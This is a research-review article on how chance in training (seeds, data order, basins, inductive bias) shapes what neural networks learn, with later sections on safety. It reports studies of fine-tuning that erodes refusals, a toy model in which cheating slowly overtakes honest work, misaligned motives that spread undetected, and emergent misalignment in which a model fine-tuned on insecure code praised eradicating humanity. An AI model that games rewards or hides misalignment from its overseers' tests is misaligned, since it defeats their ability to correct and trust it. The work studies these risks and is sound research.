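The seed controls both the starting weights and the data order, and the researchers also tested these separately. One new run combined the starting weights of one original model with the data order of another, and a second did the reverse. Pairs that shared only the starting weights had an average correlation of 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order. Pairs that shared neither averaged 0.823.

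These reruns change how to interpret experiments that fix part of the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between models with 1.3 billion weights, even when they differed only in their starting weights and not in their data order. The models might have differed almost as much if they had started from the same weights, so we can't conclude that the starting weights caused the differences.

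Changing the seed is a convenient way to get a different training run, but runs that share a seed are not guaranteed to be similar. If a model trained with seed 4 refuses an unusual request, the seed is a poor explanation, since another run with seed 4 might not refuse it. A developer who wants to keep the behaviour has to keep the weights. Fully deterministic training would reproduce the model exactly, but researchers would then have no second outcome to compare with the first.

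Post-training was far more repeatable than pretraining. Chang and colleagues repeated it for 12 models, using the same pretrained weights and post-training seed. Small hardware differences remained, but each new model had a corrected correlation of almost exactly 1 with the original. In these experiments, hardware noise had a large effect only when it could act throughout pretraining. The pretraining evidence comes from two full reruns of a single model, so repeating a seed may have a larger or smaller effect on other models.

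### What happens when other parts of training change

A fine-tuning seed can also affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. This share rose substantially in every case, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing about safety.

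The size of the increase varied. The largest gap among many comparisons was between a share of 73% with one seed and 82% with another, and it may partly reflect randomness in the models' answers. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions, most of the increase disappeared. The loss of safety therefore seems to depend mainly on the content of the new answers, which is part of the recipe, while the seed affects its size. This fits Chang and colleagues' estimate that the post-training seed explains some of the variation in overall failure rates. Fraser and colleagues did not compare which requests the models fulfilled, so the models might differ more than their overall rates do.

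Pretraining seems to affect a model's cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, more than fine-tuning data does. For example, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 biases in models built from two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination.

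Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of the biases. On a scale from 0 (groups overlap completely) to 1 (groups are fully separate), grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped heavily even when models were sorted by pretrained model. Changing the seed usually made a modest difference, although some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

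Itzhak and colleagues agree with Chang and colleagues that models keep traces of their pretraining after the same later training. But OLMo and T5 have different architectures and pretraining data, and each came from a single pretraining run. The biases may come from those differences, from chance in the pretraining run, or both. Telling these apart would require pretraining each model again, which Itzhak and colleagues did not do because of the cost.

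In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show that even a small part of pretraining can have a delayed effect. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion weights and trained each on a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages or discussions of harmful requests and unsafe answers. Each copy received 500 million more tokens (words or parts of words), about 1% of what the model had already been trained on. They then fine-tuned all six copies in the same way to refuse harmful requests.

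After fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then trained them further on examples of helpful and less helpful answers. The refusal score fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 for the copy trained on safety text. The researchers also trained the two copies by reinforcement learning to solve an arithmetic problem. Both learned the arithmetic equally well, but the refusal score fell by 16.9 points for the web-page copy and by 6.1 for the safety-text copy.

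The order of the texts also mattered in a further test, in which two copies were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The refusal rate fell by about 21 points on average in the copy trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 in the copy trained on it first. The protection was weaker when the safety text made up a smaller share of pretraining, and close to zero at about 0.01%. The protected model also refused more harmless requests.

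This is path dependence but not contingency, because Lu and colleagues chose the texts and their order. Their results show that two models can behave almost identically on the usual tests and then respond differently to the same further training, but not that accidental differences between runs have similar delayed effects. Replicate runs that agree after one stage may therefore disagree after the next, and researchers can find out only by continuing to train them.

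## Where do the differences come from, and do they resemble drift?

Chance can affect what a network learns only if training could have ended in more than one place. For most networks it could have, because they have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), if a network with D weights has to give the right number for each of n examples, and the examples constrain the weights independently, the weight settings that do this form a surface with D − n dimensions. With 100,000 weights and 10,000 examples, the weights could still change in 90,000 independent directions without causing an error on the training data.

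### Every source of chance has about the same effect

For each source of chance in training, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers, varying only that source.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test photographs on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the photographs | 0.23 | 10.7% |
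| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, they picked one weight in the first layer and changed it by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, this made accuracy differ by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The final accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but runs that differ in this way still disagree on about a tenth of the photographs.

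Each source of variation is enough on its own to produce nearly all the differences between runs, so it makes little sense to divide them into a share from the starting weights and a share from the data order. Training magnifies almost any change to the weights, however small. This effect was weaker on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, where two runs disagreed on 0.30% of images after a change to one weight and on 0.56% when all the sources varied.

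### One weight and two valleys

A model with a single weight, w, shows how a tiny difference can grow. Suppose its loss is

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.1w

Without the last term, the loss would have two equally good minimums, at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hill between them at w = 0. The last term makes the left minimum better, with a loss of about −0.1 compared with +0.1 at the right one, and moves the top of the hill to about w = 0.025. Training with small steps always goes downhill, so every run ends at the minimum on the side of the hill where it started, even if that minimum is the worse one.

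If the starting weights follow a bell curve centred on 0, the share of runs that reach the better minimum depends on the curve's width. The table also shows results for a tilt one-tenth as strong, 0.01w, which moves the top of the hill to 0.0025.

| Standard deviation of the starting weight | Tilt of 0.01 | Tilt of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 99% |

The same advantage in loss can therefore decide the outcome or barely affect it. With a tilt of 0.1, a developer who saw 99 runs in 100 reach the better minimum might conclude that training strongly favours it. If the starting weights were more widely spread, runs with the same loss would split almost evenly between the two minima.

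Two runs that start at 0.0250 and 0.0251, on either side of the hilltop, are at opposite minimums after a few hundred steps. Each step multiplies a small gap between two runs by about 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature of the loss, which is positive in a valley and negative on a hilltop. Here c is about −4 at the top, so with η = 0.01 the gap grows by about 4% per step.

A linear model, which has no hidden layers, has a convex loss, so small differences between runs do not grow if the training steps are small enough. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight in such a model changed none of its test-set predictions. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

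Real networks do not follow this arithmetic closely. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that the distance between two runs does not grow exponentially over training, as it would if every step multiplied it by the same factor. They don't know what determines the actual rate.

### When does a run settle into a basin?

One way to test whether two trained networks lie in the same valley is to measure the loss along the straight line between them. Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two networks' weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' own losses. If there is practically no barrier, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they are in the same basin. In the one-weight example, the line between the two minimums crosses the hill, and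 the barrier is about 1.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used this test to find when chance stops affecting which basin a network ends up in. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order. When they copied the network at the start, mixtures of the two finished networks usually did no better than guessing. When they copied it after 3% of training for a small image classifier, or 20% for a larger one, the finished networks were in the same basin.

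Kwok and colleagues removed all other randomness and changed only the weights of one copy. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after half of training only very large changes left any barrier between the copies. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate reduced the sensitivity at the start of training but did not remove it.

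Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with this. When they kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let them differ by chance, final accuracy varied almost as much as usual. The two findings are probably compatible, because networks in the same basin can still give different answers to individual questions. A run may settle into a basin early while many of its answers can still change.

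A barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently either, since they may compute the same thing with some of their neurons swapped. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any swaps by reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's, but the barriers did not fall. They may have missed a better ordering, but the copies had started out almost identical, so the differences were probably real.

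Networks can also behave differently without a loss barrier between them. In the earlier model that computes a·x + b·y, one run ended at a = 5 and b = 5 and another at a = 9 and b = 1. The loss is zero everywhere on the line between them because a and b always add up to 10. But when x = 1 and y = 0, the first model outputs 5 and the second outputs 9.

Pretrained networks are much less sensitive than networks with random weights, which fits the high repeatability of safety post-training described in the last section. But more pretraining does not always reduce sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from different stages of pretraining, and on two tasks the fully pretrained version had the largest barriers.

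### Two basins among one hundred BERTs

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied a version of the barrier test to the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned. They measured the loss along the line between every two models, using only ordinary sentence pairs. The models formed two groups, with low barriers inside each group and higher ones between them.

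The groups also behaved differently on HANS, the test of shortcuts. In the category that includes swapped subjects and objects, the 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% and the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The smaller group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. The larger group used sentence structure more, but often relied on a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any clause it contains. This fails on sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor."

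By a rough calculation from the group averages and spreads, group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance on this category, because the models in the larger group also differed a lot from one another. The smaller group scored slightly lower on ordinary sentence pairs, averaging 83.9% against the larger group's 84.4%. That gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so the smaller group may have been slightly worse at the task in general, although this would not explain why it did better on the clause shortcut.

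Juneja and colleagues also found two groups on another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, but the groups' average scores on the stress test were close, at 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 models fell outside the main group. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, formed no clear groups. The groups also largely disappeared when the researchers trained BERT's new classifier layer by itself before training the rest of the network. Chance can therefore produce different strategies by leading runs into separate basins, but whether it does depends on how the model is trained.

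The researchers also followed the question-matching models during training. Some near the boundary moved to the larger group, while those near the centre of either group moved further into it. More training would probably not have brought the two groups together, even though a path between such groups may exist. For the original 100 models, the researchers found a curved path between the two basins along which the loss stayed almost constant. Training does not steer models onto such a path, because the loss does not fall along it.

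### Early luck in reinforcement learning

In these experiments, chance affected the order of the training examples but not which examples the network saw. In reinforcement learning, a chance event early in training can also change which examples come later. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) notes that this feedback can give early experience too much weight. It also notes that researchers often report only average or best performance, which hides differences between runs.

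The first section showed how a few lucky attempts could give going right an early lead over seeking the coin. Geodesic's toy model shows that the lead can keep growing even without further luck. If each batch contained infinitely many attempts, the preference score for each option would change at a rate of

(probability of the option) × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose an agent goes right in 20% of attempts, seeks the coin in 10% and fails in 70%. Going right and seeking the coin each earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.3. The score for going right rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the score for seeking the coin at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Both options become more common, but the gap between their scores widens. Solving the equations shows that by the time failures have fallen to 1%, the agent goes right about 14 times as often as it seeks the coin, up from twice as often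 at the start.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that when several options tie for the highest reward in any model of this type, an option that starts out more probable than another keeps extending its lead. They also prove that options with less than the highest reward eventually disappear.

To illustrate selection between options, they fine-tuned a small language model to answer as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The results, averaged over five seeds, show little sign that chance mattered, as we would expect when one option earns more reward.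 The experiment therefore does not show what happens in a language model when two options earn the same reward.

Real batches are finite, so chance also affects the outcome. Geodesic simulated runs that all began with two equally rewarded options at the same probability. With small batches and large steps, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and smaller steps made the runs more alike.

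An early lead can even outweigh a difference in reward temporarily. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can do a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the reward. Suppose it starts with honest attempts at 10%, cheating at 1% and failure at 89%. The average reward is 0.09, so the score for honest work rises at 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071 and the score for cheating at 0.01 × 0.91 ≈ 0.009. The model therefore learns to do the task honestly first. Once honest work is common, the average reward approaches 0.8, honest work gains little, and cheating slowly takes over, so the result depends on when training stops.

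The same mathematics applies to motives. Geodesic imagines two patterns of thought, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one not, that succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever is more common at first becomes more common still, and the success rate during training follows the same curve either way, so a developer watching that curve could not tell which pattern was spreading. Geodesic leaves open how far these effects depend on how the model turns scores into probabilities.

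### How far does the comparison with genetic drift hold?

Genetic drift requires a population whose members reproduce. Supervised training has no such population, since it repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights. Replicate runs don't form one either, because they don't reproduce or compete with one another.

Soubki and colleagues get around this by treating all possible pairs of prompts and answers as the population, with the model's probabilities as each pair's share of it. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints, rewarding only correct answers, and their version of the Price equation closely tracked how far wrong hints influenced the model. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The approach works well mathematically, but answers do not reproduce independently as bacteria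 do. They all depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one answer can change the probability of others that the model never produced.

**Starting weights.** The founder effect, in which a few individuals start a new population and their genes shape it from then on, is a closer biological comparison for starting weights. Biologists usually count it as a form of drift, but the main chance event happens once, at the beginning. In the one-weight example, all the chance is in the starting weight. In larger networks, chance can also play this role early in training, before the run settles into a basin. This may be why language model runs with the same seed, and therefore the same starting weights, were only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds.

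**Noise in a flat valley.** Continuing drift would look more like a network that has already reached zero loss and wanders at random among equally good solutions. Training noise does not generally work this way. Consider a model that answers a × b when the right answer is 1, so that a = 2 and b = 0.5 is as good as a = 1 and b = 1. Suppose the trainer adds label noise, meaning that each step uses a right answer that is randomly a little too high or too low. If e is the resulting error, one step of training gives

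new a = a − ηeb  and  new b = b − ηea

and a little algebra shows that

new a² − new b² = (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²)

Since e² is positive whether the error is positive or negative, each step with a small error brings the sizes of a and b closer together. With η = 0.1 and noise of ±0.5, the difference between their squares halves in fewer than 300 steps. The steepness of the valley's walls depends on a² + b², which falls from 4.25 at the starting point to 2 when both weights equal 1, so the noise moves the model steadily towards the flattest part of the valley.

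*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that label noise has this effect in neural networks. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to longer training and other kinds of noise. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights wander randomly along the valley, which resembles drift, but also pulls them towards flatter regions. If the noise comes only from the choice of examples and the model fits every example exactly, all the gradients are zero and the weights stop moving.

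The pull can even erase the effects of chance. Li and colleagues studied a simple model learning a rule that depends on only a few of its many inputs. They proved that, with enough examples, label noise leads the model to the correct rule from almost any starting weights, whereas drift would make such runs less alike. The proof assumes a very small learning rate, η, and a number of steps proportional to 1/η², which is a million when η = 0.001, so ordinary training may stop before the pull has much effect.

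Reinforcement learning looks more like drift, because luck in sampling changes how common each behaviour is. But under drift, if seven of ten bacteria are red and colour has no effect, the expected number of reds in the next generation is still seven. In Geodesic's model, the more common of two equally good behaviours tends to increase its lead. Drift also continues when every individual is equally fit, whereas the model stops changing once every attempt succeeds, because no attempt then earns more than the average.

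### What survives of the threshold?

The biological rule compares |Ns| with 1 because a systematic advantage matters only if it is large enough relative to chance. The same is true of neural networks. In the one-weight example, the share of runs that reach the better minimum depends almost entirely on the tilt divided by the standard deviation of the starting weight, so a tilt of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives the same 60% as a tilt of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

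For the same overall amount of training, a larger batch size or a smaller learning rate reduces the effect of luck in reinforcement learning, much as a larger population reduces drift. The effect of a real advantage in reward stays about the same. With batches of B attempts and a learning rate of η, the random part of each step is proportional to η/√B. Over S steps these random parts partly cancel, leaving a total proportional to η√(S/B). If we hold the overall amount of training, ηS, constant, this total is proportional to √(η/B). This rough estimate ignores the feedback from early luck, but it fits Geodesic's simulations.

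The threshold of |Ns| = 1 does not carry over to training, because it comes from a particular model of reproduction. The starting point also matters, and |Ns| does not include it. If the starting weights in the one-weight example were centred on 0.1 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01, practically every run would end at the worse minimum. |Ns| compares a behaviour's advantage with noise, whereas *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to compare the advantage with the behaviour's starting probability. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary where it begins to dominate is close to a straight line when starting probability and task diversity are both on logarithmic scales.

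There may also be fewer chances for selection to correct a bad start. A useful mutation that disappears can arise again, and an agent that still occasionally tries a better option can learn it later, but a network in the wrong basin may never leave it. Li and colleagues note that with small steps, the time needed to jump to another basin generally grows exponentially with 1/η.

Like drift, chance in training can therefore establish a behaviour that scores no better than its rivals. But "contingency" is a more accurate name than "drift", because it does not imply a population or continual random change.

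### "Alignment drift" is a different idea

Some researchers use "drift" for changes in a single AI system over time. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, discusses the hypothesis that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment using fixed, imperfect tests. These modifications could include further training or growth of the system's long-term memory.

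This hypothesis predicts change in a particular direction. Clymer and colleagues compare its effect to adding a tiny reward for misalignment. In one of their simulations, each of 10,000 agents has some probability of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers remove the misaligned agents they detect and replace them with agents that take their traits from those that remain. Misalignment that the tests miss therefore accumulates, which is closer to selection than to genetic drift. The accumulation slows over time because agents that change quickly tend to be caught early.

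In one version of the argument, low-loss paths connect aligned models to secretly misaligned ones, and long training tends to end in the larger of the two regions, wherever it started. The curved path between the BERT basins makes the first claim more plausible. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the models that moved further into their own group as training continued, although those runs were short.

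Replicate runs would not test alignment drift, because drift is a change in one model and replicate runs show differences between models trained with the same recipe. Clymer and colleagues think the drift hypothesis is probably false for the language-model agents they discuss, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced mostly benign reasoning despite having no training in honesty or harmlessness.

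## What do separate runs have in common, and does agreement show selection?

Runs that differ only in the seed also have much in common. For example, all 100 copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, and all 150 language models shared most of the same pattern in which requests they refused. If chance were the usual explanation of trained behaviour, such agreement would be rare. But both inductive bias and selection can produce agreement.

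### One layout in four small models

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, looked for internal structures that form in every run. Their language model has only 3 million weights and two layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which let the model use earlier words when it predicts the next one. They trained it with four seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

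To find out what a head does, the researchers considered small random changes to its weights. If the changes that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting a particular word, the head probably helps to predict that word. The researchers measured how closely these two effects were related for each of the 16 heads, which gave every word in its context a list of 16 numbers. A program then drew the words as points on a flat map, placing words with similar lists close together.

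By the end of training, the map was long and thin, with separate regions for the beginnings of words, the ends of words, numbers and repeated phrases. The region for repeated phrases emerged as the model formed its induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repetitions. If "the cat" appeared earlier in the text, for example, the model predicts "cat" after a later "the". Spaces and line breaks split off into a region that the researchers call the spacing fin. They report that the layout and its development were "remarkably similar" for all four seeds, with some differences.

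Four runs of one tiny model are not many, but the result suggests that the main structures are not accidents of a single seed. Selection is a plausible explanation for the induction circuit, because a model that could not continue repetitions would predict text worse. The spacing fin depends partly on one detail of the training recipe, which is how text is cut into pieces. Each space often becomes a separate piece, so the model has many spaces to predict. Cutting the text differently might shrink the fin in every run.

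### Do different models represent things alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that agreement extends far beyond runs of the same training recipe. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process images or text. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input.

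Different networks produce lists of different lengths, so researchers compare the relations between items rather than the lists themselves. In one method, they take a photograph, find the ten other photographs whose lists are most similar to its own in one model, and do the same in another model. If the two sets of neighbours share four photographs, the overlap is 40%. Huh and colleagues found that representations became more similar as models got better at their tasks, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that this trend appears only with the neighbour measure.

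Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that one model's list for a photograph of a cat might be paired with the other model's list for a photograph of a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling has nothing to do with the content, so they counted only similarity above that level. This null hypothesis has the kind of support that Bausman and Halina ask for, because the researchers do the shuffling and know exactly what it removes.

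After the correction, the convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours across models, but how close they were varied. For example, two models might both place wolves next to dogs, but at different distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that convergence on a statistical model of the data would not show that a single underlying reality exists.

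The remaining agreement is still evidence against contingency, since these models differ in far more than their seeds. But it is agreement in how models group their inputs, which doesn't determine how they act on them. Two agents could both represent coins as similar to other coins and walls as similar to other walls, and one could still run to the coin while the other ran to the wall.

### How runs can agree when the rewards are equal

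Suppose the CoinRun agent has a few switches instead of weights. If three of them are all on, the agent recognises the coin and seeks it, whatever the other switches do. If those three aren't all on but a fourth is, the agent goes right. Otherwise it fails.

The four switches have 16 settings. Two produce a coin-seeker, seven produce an agent that goes right, and seven produce failure. On the training levels, coin-seeking and going right earn the same reward. Somebody who tries settings at random until one works therefore has a seven in nine (78%) chance of getting an agent that goes right.

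Now suppose that recognising the coin takes ten switches. Going right then accounts for 1,023 of the 1,025 settings that work, or 99.8%. Nearly every run produces the same behaviour, although it never earned more than the alternative. Reward explains why the agent succeeds at all, because it rules out the settings that fail. The number of settings explains which kind of success is common:

probability of a behaviour = settings that produce it and fit the training data / all settings that fit the training data

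Real weights vary continuously, so volume in weight space replaces the number of settings. Real training also follows the gradient instead of guessing. Researchers have tested in two ways whether it still produces each outcome about as often as guessing would.

### A million trained networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often training reaches a particular function with how often random weights would produce it. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the step-by-step procedure described in the first section. In the main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The researchers then recorded its answers to 100 new images and treated each possible pattern of answers as a separate function. There are 2^100 such patterns, about 10^30, and a network of this size could in principle fit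 the training images and still produce any of them.

They trained the network a million times from different random starting weights, stopped each run once it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each pattern appeared. Guessing random weights until some fit all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the other probability mathematically. As a network's layers become wider, the distribution of functions its random weights produce approaches a Gaussian process, which researchers can calculate with directly. They restricted this distribution to functions that fit the training images and drew a million samples from it.

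The same few dozen patterns made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average pattern had a probability of about 10^−30. The researchers found similar agreement with other versions of the training procedure, other architectures, and data that included photographs of clothing and film reviews. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier reported such a match for networks that learned artificial logical rules. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the inductive bias comes mainly from how the architecture turns weights into functions, and only secondarily from the training procedure.

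A factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it could be the difference between a behaviour that appears in 5% of runs and one that appears in half of them. The test images were also of the same kind as the training images, so the experiment does not show that the match holds for out-of-distribution behaviour. Larger tests are hard because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

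The match also depends on a strong bias. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the training labels with random ones, trained networks misclassified 13.4% of test images, compared with 5.8% for functions drawn from the Gaussian process. The patterns that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability for random weights but only 24.3% for training.

Even in the main experiment, a run could end with any of several dozen common patterns. The bias set the probability of each pattern, and chance determined which one a given run produced.

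### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues found network weights by guessing. Their program set every weight at random, checked whether the network classified all the training examples correctly, and started again if it did not. This is possible only with very little data. Answers chosen by coin toss would fit 32 examples from two categories about once in 4.3 billion tries.

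Chiang and colleagues used a network with more than 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images, according to the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Some settings of the weights classify all the training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, so fitting the training data doesn't guarantee generalisation. Yet networks with guessed weights generalised about as well as trained ones. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalise well occupy much more of weight space than solutions which don't.

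They compared guessed and trained networks only within groups with similar training loss, after correcting for the size of the weights. They acknowledge in their slides that trained networks would otherwise have done much better, because most guessed networks had a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem. Chiang and colleagues had started their training runs from weights between −1 and 1, which is large for this network. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is tiny once every training image is classified correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training effectively stops early. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method. From the original starting weights, training reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing reached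 82.8%. From starting weights on the usual smaller scale, training reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant does not change which category the network predicts.

They also varied the network's width and depth. Extra width helped trained networks but not guessed ones, so they attribute that benefit to the training procedure. Extra depth hurt both, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture.

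In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) asked whether the answer depends on the amount of data. They allowed each weight only two values, −1 and +1, so that the possible settings of the weights could in principle be counted. Their program moved through these settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and it was increasingly steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. How strongly it had to be steered away from a combination shows roughly how many settings produce it. The table gives the results for their basic network of about 76,000 weights on handwritten digits, where random answers would score 10%.

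| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank in most of their other comparisons, although for a deeper network on the same digits it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Mingard and colleagues had also found a closer match with more training data. Volume seems to predict where training ends up better when the data constrain the solution more. But a gap of 13.5 points is still large, and both two-valued weights and training sets of 600 images are far from current practice.

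*Neural Redshift* (2024) explains why good solutions might occupy more volume than bad ones. Networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the data tends to generalise. The guessing result held with a different loss, but not with an architecture that lacks this bias towards simplicity. The bias is an inductive one, like the switches in the CoinRun example, and it can make runs agree without any difference in reward.

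### Common forms arrive first in evolution too

Mingard and colleagues compare their result with an effect in evolution called the arrival of the frequent. RNA is a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape. Far more chains fold into some shapes than into others, so random mutation usually finds those shapes first. A rarer shape may never appear in time for selection to act on it, even if it would have worked better. The shapes of natural RNA occur about as often as random sampling of chains would predict. Mingard and colleagues call the analogy intriguing but say it needs further work.

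Separate populations would diverge under genetic drift, but a bias in which mutations arise pushes them in the same direction, as the bias towards G and C did in Galtier's example. The same change appearing in several populations is therefore weaker evidence for selection than it seems. Mayr's fleas are convincing evidence for selection because their bristles match their hosts' hair, which we would not expect from a mutation bias.

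### Broad misconduct after narrow training

A well-known alignment result shows how selection, inductive bias and chance can each explain part of one behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When they asked it about subjects other than programming, it sometimes gave harmful answers, including support for eradicating humanity. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misconduct after narrow fine-tuning.

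*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the fine-tuning data contained secure code, or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching. Fine-tuning on code was therefore not enough to cause it. Its frequency depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

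Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with two seeds each. For each seed, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and one on secure code, and a separate model scored both copies' answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored, for the five models with a significant difference on at least one seed. "Base" marks a model without instruction training.

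| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the top two models as consistently misaligned. But the other three moved in the same direction on both seeds, so the seed may have affected only the size of the effect, not whether it occurred. Seed 200 also gave the larger difference in all five models. If it put the examples in the same order for every model, that order may have contributed to the larger difference, but five models are too few to tell.

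Both consistent models have more than 200 billion weights, and the effect grew with model size. Other training data can produce the effect in much smaller models. After Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on bad medical, financial or sports advice, 27% to 35% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

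### Is it easier to misbehave in general?

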